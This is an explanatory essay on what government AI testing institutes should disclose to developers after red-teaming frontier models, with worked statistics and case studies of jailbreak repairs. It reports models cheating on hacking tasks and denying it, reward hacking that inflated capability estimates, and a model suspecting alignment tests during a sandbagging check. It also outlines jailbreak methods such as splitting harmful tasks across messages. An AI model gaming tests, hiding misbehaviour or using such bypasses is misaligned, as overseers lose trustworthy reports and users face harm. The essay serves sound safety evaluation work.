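# What Government Evaluators Should Tell AI Developers After Testing a Frontier Model

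## Which governments test frontier models, and how the question arose

Several governments now run public bodies that test frontier AI models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable yet built. Much of this testing takes place in the days or weeks before a model's public release. The best-known testers are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

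After each test, the government team has to decide how much to tell the developer. Suppose a team has finished testing an unreleased model and has found a way of wording requests that gets usable hacking advice out of it. The company wants to launch next week. The team could send everything it has, including the prompts, the model's replies, the settings and the scoring rules. Or it could send one line saying that the safeguards fell short, and leave the company to find out why. In practice, the institutes share something in between, and they have been working out how much as they go.

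### What the tests look for

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to perform at its best. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published jointly by the British and American institutes in July 2026, measured, among other things, how often the Chinese model could turn a known software weakness into a working attack. A safeguard test checks whether a model's protections stop people from misusing it. The New York Times reported that British testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in spring 2026. A behaviour test looks at what a model tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving its users or breaking rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when the British institute checked five frontier models for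 cheating on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

Much of the work is red-teaming, in which people play the attacker. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, described it as having experts in a field test a model's abilities and try to break its safeguards. In one session that The New York Times watched, four experts first asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. The team then ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Evaluators also use automated question sets, tests of agents (AI systems that plan and use tools over many steps), and "uplift" studies, which compare how much a model helps someone do harm with how much existing tools such as internet search would help.

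What evaluators have to report depends on the kind of test. A jailbreak, an attack that gets past a model's safeguards, exposes a fault that engineers can fix. Skill at writing attack code isn't the same kind of fault, since much of it is ordinary programming skill, and developers are more likely to respond by strengthening the protections around the model or limiting who can use it. Evaluators therefore ask for different access in the two cases. To measure capability, they want the safeguards off, because a refusal hides what the model could have done. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that the British institute asked companies for a "helpful only" version of each model, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, alongside the version that customers will get.

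Time is short in either case. The same post describes three tiers of testing. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. Standard tests, with some manual work, take one to two weeks, and the most intensive ones take several weeks. To save time, the institute drafts its reports before it receives the model, including the headline statements it expects to make. It therefore decides some of what a report will contain before it has any findings.

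### The two institutes and their agreements

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak's government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, and it took its present name in February 2025. It tested 16 models in its first year without statutory backing (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees. It had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, but it still had no regulatory power.

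So the company decides whether to hand over a model and, after testing, whether to change it. In its 2024 statement, the institute called its work a secondary check, gave no warranty that its feedback was accurate, and left release decisions to the developers. Its researchers also get no information about how companies train their top models, which presumably makes it easier for them to demonstrate a fault than to explain it.

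CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Commerce Department. It is smaller than the British institute, with about $10 million for 2026. The New York Times put the British institute's government backing at £360 million but didn't give the period this covers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Its agreements with developers carry the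 older names.

The first of those agreements, made with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, gave the American institute a framework for access to major new models before and after release. The institute said in NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, that it planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

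In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements' purposes as information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding within government of what AI can do. Developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from across government may take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

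Two of those purposes have somewhat different requirements. Improving the product requires giving the company feedback, but an evaluator could inform the government with a report that the developer never sees. NIST did not specify in either announcement how detailed the feedback would be or how soon it would arrive. When the White House finalised voluntary hacking tests under Executive Order 14409 in August 2026, it also gave no immediate details of how it would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026).

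Voluntary access can also disappear quickly. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relies on a report in the Telegraph. Neither company had confirmed the arrangement when those articles appeared. An institute that can't compel companies to hand over their models has to give them a reason to keep doing it, and useful findings are the most obvious one.

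### The dispute of February 2024

Companies raised the question within three months of the British institute's launch. At the Bletchley summit, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that volunteered their models for testing and accepted that they might have to make changes if the institute found faults. By early February 2024 they wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen after a bad result, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Gale (2024), *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*. MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models* also lists the choice of tests and the feedback process. The complaints came from unnamed people close to the companies, so it is hard to tell how many companies shared them or how strongly.

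A government spokesperson said the institute would share findings with developers "as appropriate", and that the government expected companies to act on any risks before launch. This left the companies' question largely unanswered, because the spokesperson did not say which findings the institute would share or what companies should do about them.

On 9 February, a day after Gale's article, the institute published its approach to evaluations. It said it would keep the details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed", and would publish only a selection of results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national-security material. The institute didn't explain what it meant by manipulation. It probably meant that a developer who knows the questions can prepare the model for them, and the government then can't learn much from the score about how the model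 handles anything else.

The two sides' positions were partly compatible. An institute can tell a company how many weeks a test will take, and what will happen if it finds a fault, without revealing any test questions. But some of what the companies wanted did conflict with secrecy. A developer that receives a finding with no method attached and an explicit disclaimer of accuracy can do little to check it, yet may be asked to delay a launch because of it.

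### How practice has moved since

The institute made part of its method public within months. By the Seoul summit in May 2024, it had released Inspect, its software for running tests, for anyone to use. It had also published headline results from tests of publicly available models, as the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* records. Inspect let outsiders see how a test runs, but not the questions that the institute kept for its own use.

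In *Early lessons*, which looks back on its first year, the institute took a softer line than in February. It wrote that developers could improve their safeguards after feedback on specific attacks, or on areas where a model complies with plainly harmful requests. It wanted to work out with companies how much to share so that they could trust the results and make effective repairs "without revealing our full testing methodology". The word "full" implies that some of the method would be revealed. The institute also sought guarantees that companies would not log its tests, presumably because the logs would give a developer the test questions even if the final report left them out. It was still working on how to tell developers about findings that touch on national security.

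Since then the exchange has become fairly routine. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic fixed security weaknesses that the two institutes had reported to them. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at the British institute, told The New York Times in May 2026 that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. That is one evaluator's account, and the newspaper also reported that the institute keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies.

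In the United States, general methods are increasingly published while specific test questions stay secret. In November 2026 the renamed centre asked for public comment on a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A month earlier, the company Scale AI had unveiled DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions about procedures that could be used for good or harm. Scale developed the questions with the centre and has run them on roughly 30 frontier models. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, doing well on familiar questions without being equally good at the subject. Scale therefore made sure that no model had seen the questions before, and withheld the data. The same worry arose in February 2024, when the secrecy covered the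 whole approach and not only the questions.

### A full report or a bare verdict

There are two pure answers to what the team should send the company. The argument for one is that it helps the company repair the model it is about to release, while the argument for the other is that it keeps the test usable on later models.

The first answer is a full report, with every finding and the inputs and settings the developer needs to reproduce each failure. The strongest reason for it is that engineers can't reliably fix a failure they can't reproduce. If the government knows how to get weapons instructions out of a model but tells the company only that the model failed, the company has to rediscover the attack, and anyone who finds it first can use it in the meantime.

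The second answer is to give the developer only a verdict, such as pass or fail, or above or below a threshold. The strongest reason for this is that a test is good evidence only while nobody has tuned the model to it. A developer who has the questions and scoring rules can raise the score without making the model less dangerous, perhaps unintentionally, and the government may then have no test left that can detect this.

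## What a test result contains, from a one-word verdict to a full record

An evaluator can give a developer a bare verdict, a full report, or one of several levels of detail in between. Suppose an institute tests the safeguards of a new chatbot. Its testers make 200 attempts to get help with hacking, 50 in each of four areas. Under the institute's rule, the chatbot passes if its safeguards fail in no more than 5% of attempts. They fail six times, or 3%, so it passes. The institute then decides how far down the table below to go when it reports the result to the developer.

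| Level of detail | What the developer reads |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "Pass." |
| Score by domain | Failures: network scanning 0 of 50, attack code 5 of 50, phishing emails 1 of 50, avoiding detection 0 of 50. |
| Vulnerability class and severity | "The safeguards check each message separately. A harmful task split into harmless-looking messages can get through. Severity: high." |
| Example failures with reproduction steps | The exact four messages that produced working attack code, in order, with the model version and settings. The sequence worked in 7 of 10 repeats. |
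| Full transcripts | All 200 conversations, including the 194 that the institute scored as safe. |
| Test items and scoring method | The bank of 600 requests from which the institute drew its 200, and the instructions it gave its graders. |
| Advice on the repair | "Have the filter read the whole conversation. Then check that the chatbot still answers ordinary programming questions." |

### What a pass leaves out

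With only the verdict, the developer can go ahead with the launch or, after a fail, delay it, but it can't do much else. It also doesn't know how close the result was, and this one was fairly close. Another 200 attempts of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different number of failures, so the true failure rate, meaning the rate over unlimited attempts, may differ noticeably from 3%.

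Statisticians describe this doubt with a confidence interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with what the testers saw. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for proportions. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the two ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For six failures in 200, the 95% confidence interval is 3.9% plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, or about 1.4% to 6.4%. The "95%" means that if the institute repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

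Here the interval extends past the 5% limit, so the chatbot's true failure rate could be over the limit, with the low count due to chance. A chatbot that truly failed 5% of the time would have six or fewer failures in 200 attempts about one time in eight. Even with no failures in 200 attempts, the interval would include true rates of up to about 1.9%.

More testing narrows the interval. Fifteen failures in 500 attempts is also 3%, but the interval is then 1.8% to 4.9%, just below the 5% limit. The institute could also use a stricter rule and pass a model only if the whole interval is below 5%. Six failures in 200 would then be a fail. A developer who reads only "pass" doesn't know which rule the institute used. Adding "6 of 200, limit 5%" would resolve most of this uncertainty without revealing the test's content.

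*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, and the interval runs from 74% to 89%. A second model that gets 87 right may therefore be no better.

The weakness of an interval is that it treats the attempts as random draws from one pool. Attacks on a safeguard rarely fit this assumption, because a person who finds a method that works will keep using it. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a guide to statistical models for AI evaluation, lists unstated assumptions among the common problems in analysing and reporting benchmark results.

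### What each further level adds

Scores by domain show the developer where the failures occurred. Five of the six came from requests for attack code, where the failure rate was 10%, twice the limit. With only 50 attempts, the interval is wide, from about 4% to 21%, but the developer has a reason to assign engineers to that area or restrict it at launch.

The British and American institutes published scores of this kind after jointly testing OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, having shared their findings with the company before release. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges in the American test, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the British institute's different set of hacking challenges, o1 solved 36% of the "apprentice" level tasks, against 46% for the best comparison model. Some of the difference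 between the two results may be chance, since the American gap amounts to four challenges. The institutes' overall summary, that o1 was largely on a par with the other models, seems fair, but a developer who had only the summary wouldn't know that o1 was ahead on one test and behind on the other.

The developer can't tell from a score why the safeguards failed. For that it needs the vulnerability class, the weakness that a family of attacks exploits. In the invented test, the filter's weakness is that it reads one message at a time. Suppose the testers split a task across messages in only eight of the 200 attempts, all requests for attack code, and succeeded five times. The 3% is then an average over many methods that almost never worked and one that worked more often than not, and anyone who seriously wants attack code will use that one. Once the developer knows this, it can check whether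 splitting also works for phishing, or for biology, which the institute didn't test. The severity rating helps it decide whether to fix the weakness before launch.

Reproduction steps let engineers confirm the fault and check whether a change has fixed it. The number of repeats matters because a chatbot's replies vary between tries. An engineer who tries the four messages once has a 30% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A working attack can also change how severe a company considers a flaw. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers first thought two flaws in its agent were useless to an attacker, until researchers combined them with a known hijacking technique.

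Full transcripts also include the attempts that the institute counted as safe. Suppose that in nine of those the chatbot started writing attack code before a separate filter cut it off. The developer would learn that the model hadn't refused and that only the filter had stopped it. The developer could also dispute the scoring. For example, if the one phishing failure turns out to be an ordinary marketing email, the failure count drops to five.

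Transcripts also contain every request the testers made, so an institute that sends them has already disclosed the test items used in that run. If it also shares the rest of the question bank and the scoring method, the developer can run the whole test itself on each new version of the model and check whether the graders' instructions measure the right thing.

The scoring method can hide a difference in ability between two models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o1 and its successor o3. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from several options. When the test's makers used a harder format, which required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

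This level is also the one evaluators have most reason to withhold. NIST withholds it in a programme that, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, prevents models from being exposed to the test data in advance.

Advice on the repair is last in the table, but the institute can give it without providing everything listed before it. For example, it could tell the developer to filter whole conversations, and not send any transcripts. Good advice saves the developer some of the diagnosis, and an institute that has tested several companies' models may have seen which repairs kept working. But the institute usually can't see how the company trained the model, so its advice may be less reliable than its findings.

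ISED suggests choosing the level of detail by audience. Developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, while the public should get enough to understand the result but not instructions for repeating the attack. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material under controls.

### What OpenAI asks evaluators to state

Whichever level the evaluator chooses, the reader also needs to know how the evaluator got the result. OpenAI, itself a developer, lists what a report should include in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026). It wants the report to state what claim the test supports: that a model has a certain capability, that its safeguards withstand a certain attack, or that one model outperforms another. The report should then describe the content of the test and the system tested, meaning the model together with its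 safeguards, its tools and its "harness", the software that lets the model remember earlier steps and retry after mistakes.

OpenAI also asks evaluators to report the test's budget, which covers the number of attempts, computing effort, time and cost. In one British test of hacking skill, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of the range. A score from such a test is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. For the same reason, OpenAI wants evaluators to explain their elicitation, or how they tried to draw out the model's best performance.

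The last item is validity checks. A score can be too high because the model has already seen the questions (contamination), or too low because of refusals, broken tasks or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI gives most attention to reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scorer instead of doing the work.

Its example comes from METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it expects the model to complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes were reward hacking, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

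Finding such cases takes a lot of reading. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes roughly 1,000 runs for each model. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review those before settling the scores. A developer that received only the 13-hour figure, or only the 6-hour one, could not check the reviewers' judgement.

A month after OpenAI's post, METR (2026) found a much worse case in GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust.

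METR still concluded that the model was below the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A reader told only "below" would not have known that METR's own main measurement had more or less failed.

OpenAI has a stake in these requests because the tests are of its own models. A company can use a detailed report to contest a result it dislikes, and removing reward-hacked successes lowers a capability estimate, which may keep a model under a threshold that would require added protections. But some of the requests could also make OpenAI's models look riskier. Larger budgets and better elicitation tend to raise capability scores, and OpenAI also tells safeguard testers to use the strongest credible attack.

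OpenAI asks for enough detail to understand what the tasks measure, subject to security and confidentiality, but not for the test items themselves. It also recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible. An evaluator could therefore meet most of OpenAI's requests and still keep its question bank secret.

### How the STREAM standard compares

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote an earlier standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for what developers tell the public. After consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, they set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test relates to, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for each criterion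 it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but not red-teaming.

The two lists overlap on the tested system and on elicitation. STREAM goes further on what a score means by asking developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they decided this before running the test. In one of its sample answers, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level laboratory skills, while a higher score is only minor evidence that it has them and calls for more testing. This is still a kind of verdict, but it is far more informative than "pass" because it includes how strong the evidence is for each outcome.

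STREAM also includes questions about disagreements over the interpretation and about how long the company had to consider the results before release. OpenAI's list includes neither. But STREAM's checklist has no item for reward hacking, which accounts for most of the uncertainty in METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

STREAM doesn't penalise a developer for leaving out hazardous details, as long as an independent body such as an AI safety institute has seen them and signs a short statement (an attestation) saying so.

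Reed and colleagues compared three company reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard and found seven criteria that none of the reports met. None included an example question or full details of elicitation. One was OpenAI's report on o3, published a year before OpenAI asked evaluators to describe their elicitation. Comparing these reports with STREAM is slightly unfair, because the companies wrote them before the standard existed.

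### Which level suits which test

After a capability test, the developer mainly needs a score it can interpret, to help it decide whether to add protections or restrict access. The decision depends on which of the model's skills are strong, how they compare with the company's thresholds, and how much an attacker would have to spend. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If a model breaks into a test network one time in 20, at £10 a try, a break-in costs about £200 on average, so the low success rate is not very reassuring. Transcripts may help the company decide what its filters should catch, but it can usually decide whether to restrict access without them.

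Behaviour tests are harder to report, and OpenAI left them outside its guidance. It does describe one test of deliberate underperformance, in which the research group Apollo indicated to GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove its skills or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. The score alone would have misled a reader, who needed the reasoning to see the problem.

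The same reasoning and scenarios could help a developer train away the visible behaviour without removing the underlying tendency. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection. Because the detail that makes a behaviour finding trustworthy is also risky to share, an evaluator might reasonably describe the tendency and the conditions that brought it out, but keep the scenarios for later use.

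A safeguard failure gives the developer something specific to repair, so the vulnerability class and the reproduction steps are the most useful details to report. When the British institute tested GPT-5.5, its red team found a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The team used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to build software that inserted the bypass into the conversation and kept it there across turns. OpenAI already knew the harmful requests because it had supplied them, but it didn't know the method of attack or roughly how much effort an attacker would need.

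There is less official guidance for this kind of test. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, deals mainly with automated capability tests and excludes safeguard tests, behaviour tests and the interpretation of results. The network has ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union. The US draft that *Best Practice* builds on, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is also limited to automated benchmarks. For safeguards, UK AISI, the British institute, has published principles and a template of questions, partly to standardise how developers present their results to outsiders.

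## How detailed findings become repairs

An evaluator's finding usually becomes a repair in five steps. The evaluator reports a failure, the developer reproduces it, engineers diagnose which part of the system allowed it, they change that part, and testers attack the system again.

OpenAI described its own repair process in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks on a computer. After receiving a jailbreak, a "rapid remediation" team may check whether it can reproduce the attack and whether the company's systems missed it. The team may then patch the automated filters, update the written policy and the company's safety tests, and decide whether the model needs retraining.

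Diagnosis takes work because the protections have several layers. OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. A separate, fast classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) picks out text about biology and sends it to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether the user may see it. A successful attack gets past all of these layers, and the right repair depends on which one should have caught it. For example, if the fast classifier didn't recognise the text as biology, retraining the reasoning model wouldn't help, because the text never reached it.

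A developer therefore needs a record of how each failure happened. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI now asks private testers to submit their "attack trajectories", the full course of each attack, so that it can reproduce and fix what they find.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the fullest account. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the product was built, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where they were logged in.

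OpenAI wrote that CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections would block an attack, though CyberScoop attributed this first impression to OpenAI's engineers. The team then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

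OpenAI would have learned from a score alone that something was badly wrong with a product already in public use, and it might have switched part of the product off. But its engineers would have had to search the whole product for two flaws they had previously missed, and they could hardly have found them in a day except by luck. The working attack also mattered, because OpenAI might have delayed acting on a report of two apparently harmless flaws.

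OpenAI's account doesn't mention a retest by CAISI, so the "one business day" is the company's own measure of when the fault was fixed.

### A summer of reports from the British institute

The British institute's work with OpenAI in 2025 was broader and took longer. From May, its testers looked for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

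Some reports led to engineering changes in the product, others to corrections in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to further training of its classifiers. The institute also found faults in the product's configuration that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the configuration. A test of the model alone would probably have missed these faults, because they weren't in the model.

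In return, OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, "helpful only" models, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. Testers who can read a monitor's reasoning can often see why it let something through, so their report can include part of the diagnosis.

The ChatGPT Agent system card reports that, over four rounds of testing and patching earlier in this work, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to send the updated system back for more testing. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* called this the first case its writer knew of in which a government body had directly made a model safer.

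According to OpenAI, the institute thinks the full moderation system became substantially stronger during the collaboration. Towards the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing, but OpenAI had disabled bans for the testers. The claim is only that attacks had become harder, so the institute may still have been finding them at the end.

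### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic published its account on 12 September 2025, the same day as OpenAI. Both institutes had tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a defence system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes findings from before and after those models were released. The teams were in daily contact during critical phases.

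Anthropic responded to most of these findings with patches or better detection. It patched a weakness that let attackers bypass the early classifiers entirely. Testers also found several ways to disguise requests, so Anthropic improved its detection of disguised requests.

Anthropic responded differently when the testers developed a sophisticated universal jailbreak that the standard detection methods missed. It restructured its safeguards to address the underlying class of vulnerability, rather than blocking only that attack.

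Like OpenAI, Anthropic gave the testers unusual access, including details of how its safeguards were designed and a live view of the classifiers' scores. A tester who can watch the scores change can learn which parts of an attack matter. That presumably made it easier to explain the weakness to Anthropic, rather than just report that one attack had worked.

### What the detail contributed

The table gives a rough estimate of the least information that would have pointed the developer to each repair.

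| Finding | Repair | Least detail needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Fix within one business day | Location of the flaws, and a working attack to show their severity |
| Faults in OpenAI's product configuration | Changes to the configuration | Examples of content that escaped moderation |
| Universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitors | Further training and measurement of the monitoring system | The attacks themselves |
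| Sophisticated jailbreak against Anthropic's classifiers | New safeguard architecture | Vulnerability class, with an example as proof |

A verdict alone wouldn't have been enough for any of these repairs. A score for each domain could have prompted OpenAI to look harder at biology, but the company was already looking there. Scores are more useful before a repair, when they help a company decide what to fix first, and afterward, when they can show whether the change worked.

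However, a large developer can do some of the searching itself. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, the equivalent of running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that with blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the best jailbreak from this search and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI made further changes.

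So a company that received only "fail" might find some of the faults itself. But the British institute was also testing GPT-5.6 and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, so outside reports were still useful despite OpenAI's own large search.

### Repairing one attack or a whole class

In the invented chatbot test, the developer could block the four messages that together produced attack code. The reproduction steps would fail, and the developer could truthfully report that it had fixed the example, but an attacker who reworded the messages would still get attack code. To repair the vulnerability class, the developer would have to make the filter read the whole conversation.

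Repairing a whole class of flaws usually has more drawbacks than repairing only the one evaluators found. It may require a new design, and a stricter filter may block more legitimate users. GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that this interferes with some harmless work. A company under pressure to launch may well prefer the narrower repair.

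Anthropic's restructuring is the clearest attempt among the 2025 cases to repair a whole class of vulnerabilities. Its post doesn't describe the new design or how well that design resisted related attacks, so outsiders can't judge how much of the class the repair covered.

The GPT-5.6 results are less encouraging. After several rounds of reports and improvements, OpenAI wrote that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" the British institute had found. The institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as developing attack code and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. By contrast, OpenAI said it had mitigated all the findings of four private testing organisations before launch. Its more cautious wording about the British findings may mean that some of those jailbreaks were not fully fixed.

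A developer can check whether a repair covers a whole class of attacks by varying the original attack. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It reran known jailbreaks as regression tests, which check that old faults haven't returned, and then tried systematic variations on them. OpenAI reports that neither the previously reported hacking jailbreaks nor the variations produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. The result for the variations is better evidence of a broad repair, because a narrow patch could have stopped the original jailbreaks.

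Searches for entirely new techniques found more jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against those too. Fixing one class of jailbreak leaves the others open, and OpenAI describes jailbreaks as "endemic" to AI models. But four private organisations found no jailbreak in Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, which suggests the safeguards had probably become harder to bypass.

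### The unchecked repair of GPT-5.5

The British institute developed a universal jailbreak against GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards.

The institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration issue, according to the company's system card for GPT-5.5. The card doesn't explain the issue or mention a later retest.

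Other outside testers did try the final version, and OpenAI reports that this version blocked all the high-severity hacking jailbreaks they had found and verified. This is some evidence that the safeguards had improved, but OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether anyone tried the British jailbreak again.

The institute had supplied a detailed finding and the company had responded, but the last step, a retest, was missing. A company's report that it has made a change is weaker evidence than a retest, especially when the original attack took so little time to develop.

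### How strong the evidence is

Most of what is public about these repairs comes from the companies that made them. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts in September 2025, the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* referred readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did the same, adding that the posts described concrete improvements from CAISI's work. The institutes therefore endorsed the accounts in general terms, but neither statement lists the findings or the repairs that had passed a retest.

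Successes are also more likely to reach the public. A company has little reason to write a blog post about a report it ignored or a patch that failed. The 2026 system cards ease this worry a little, because OpenAI disclosed the unverified repair of GPT-5.5 and the repeated jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

The lack of a comparison group is a harder problem. No developer received only scores for similar faults over the same months, so it isn't possible to tell how many repairs depended on the extra detail. OpenAI's biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing in three campaigns, which may account for some of the improvement.

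The British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The figure doesn't show what caused the improvement, and the institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

An institute could get better evidence by sending developers full reproduction steps for a random half of its less serious findings and only the vulnerability class for the rest, then retesting them all a month later. It couldn't reasonably do this with severe faults, since withholding the details might leave the public exposed for longer.

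Without such a trial, the case for detailed findings is strongest where it is obvious how the details led to a repair. OpenAI took a day to fix the two flaws CAISI found, and probably could not have worked that fast without knowing where they were. Detailed reports plausibly made whole safeguard systems much stronger, but this is less certain.

### Why timing limits the value of detail

A company that learns of a fault before launch can retrain the model, redesign a safeguard or postpone the release. After launch, a company can still change a product that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. But attackers can exploit the fault until the change is ready, and a redesign takes longer than a software fix.

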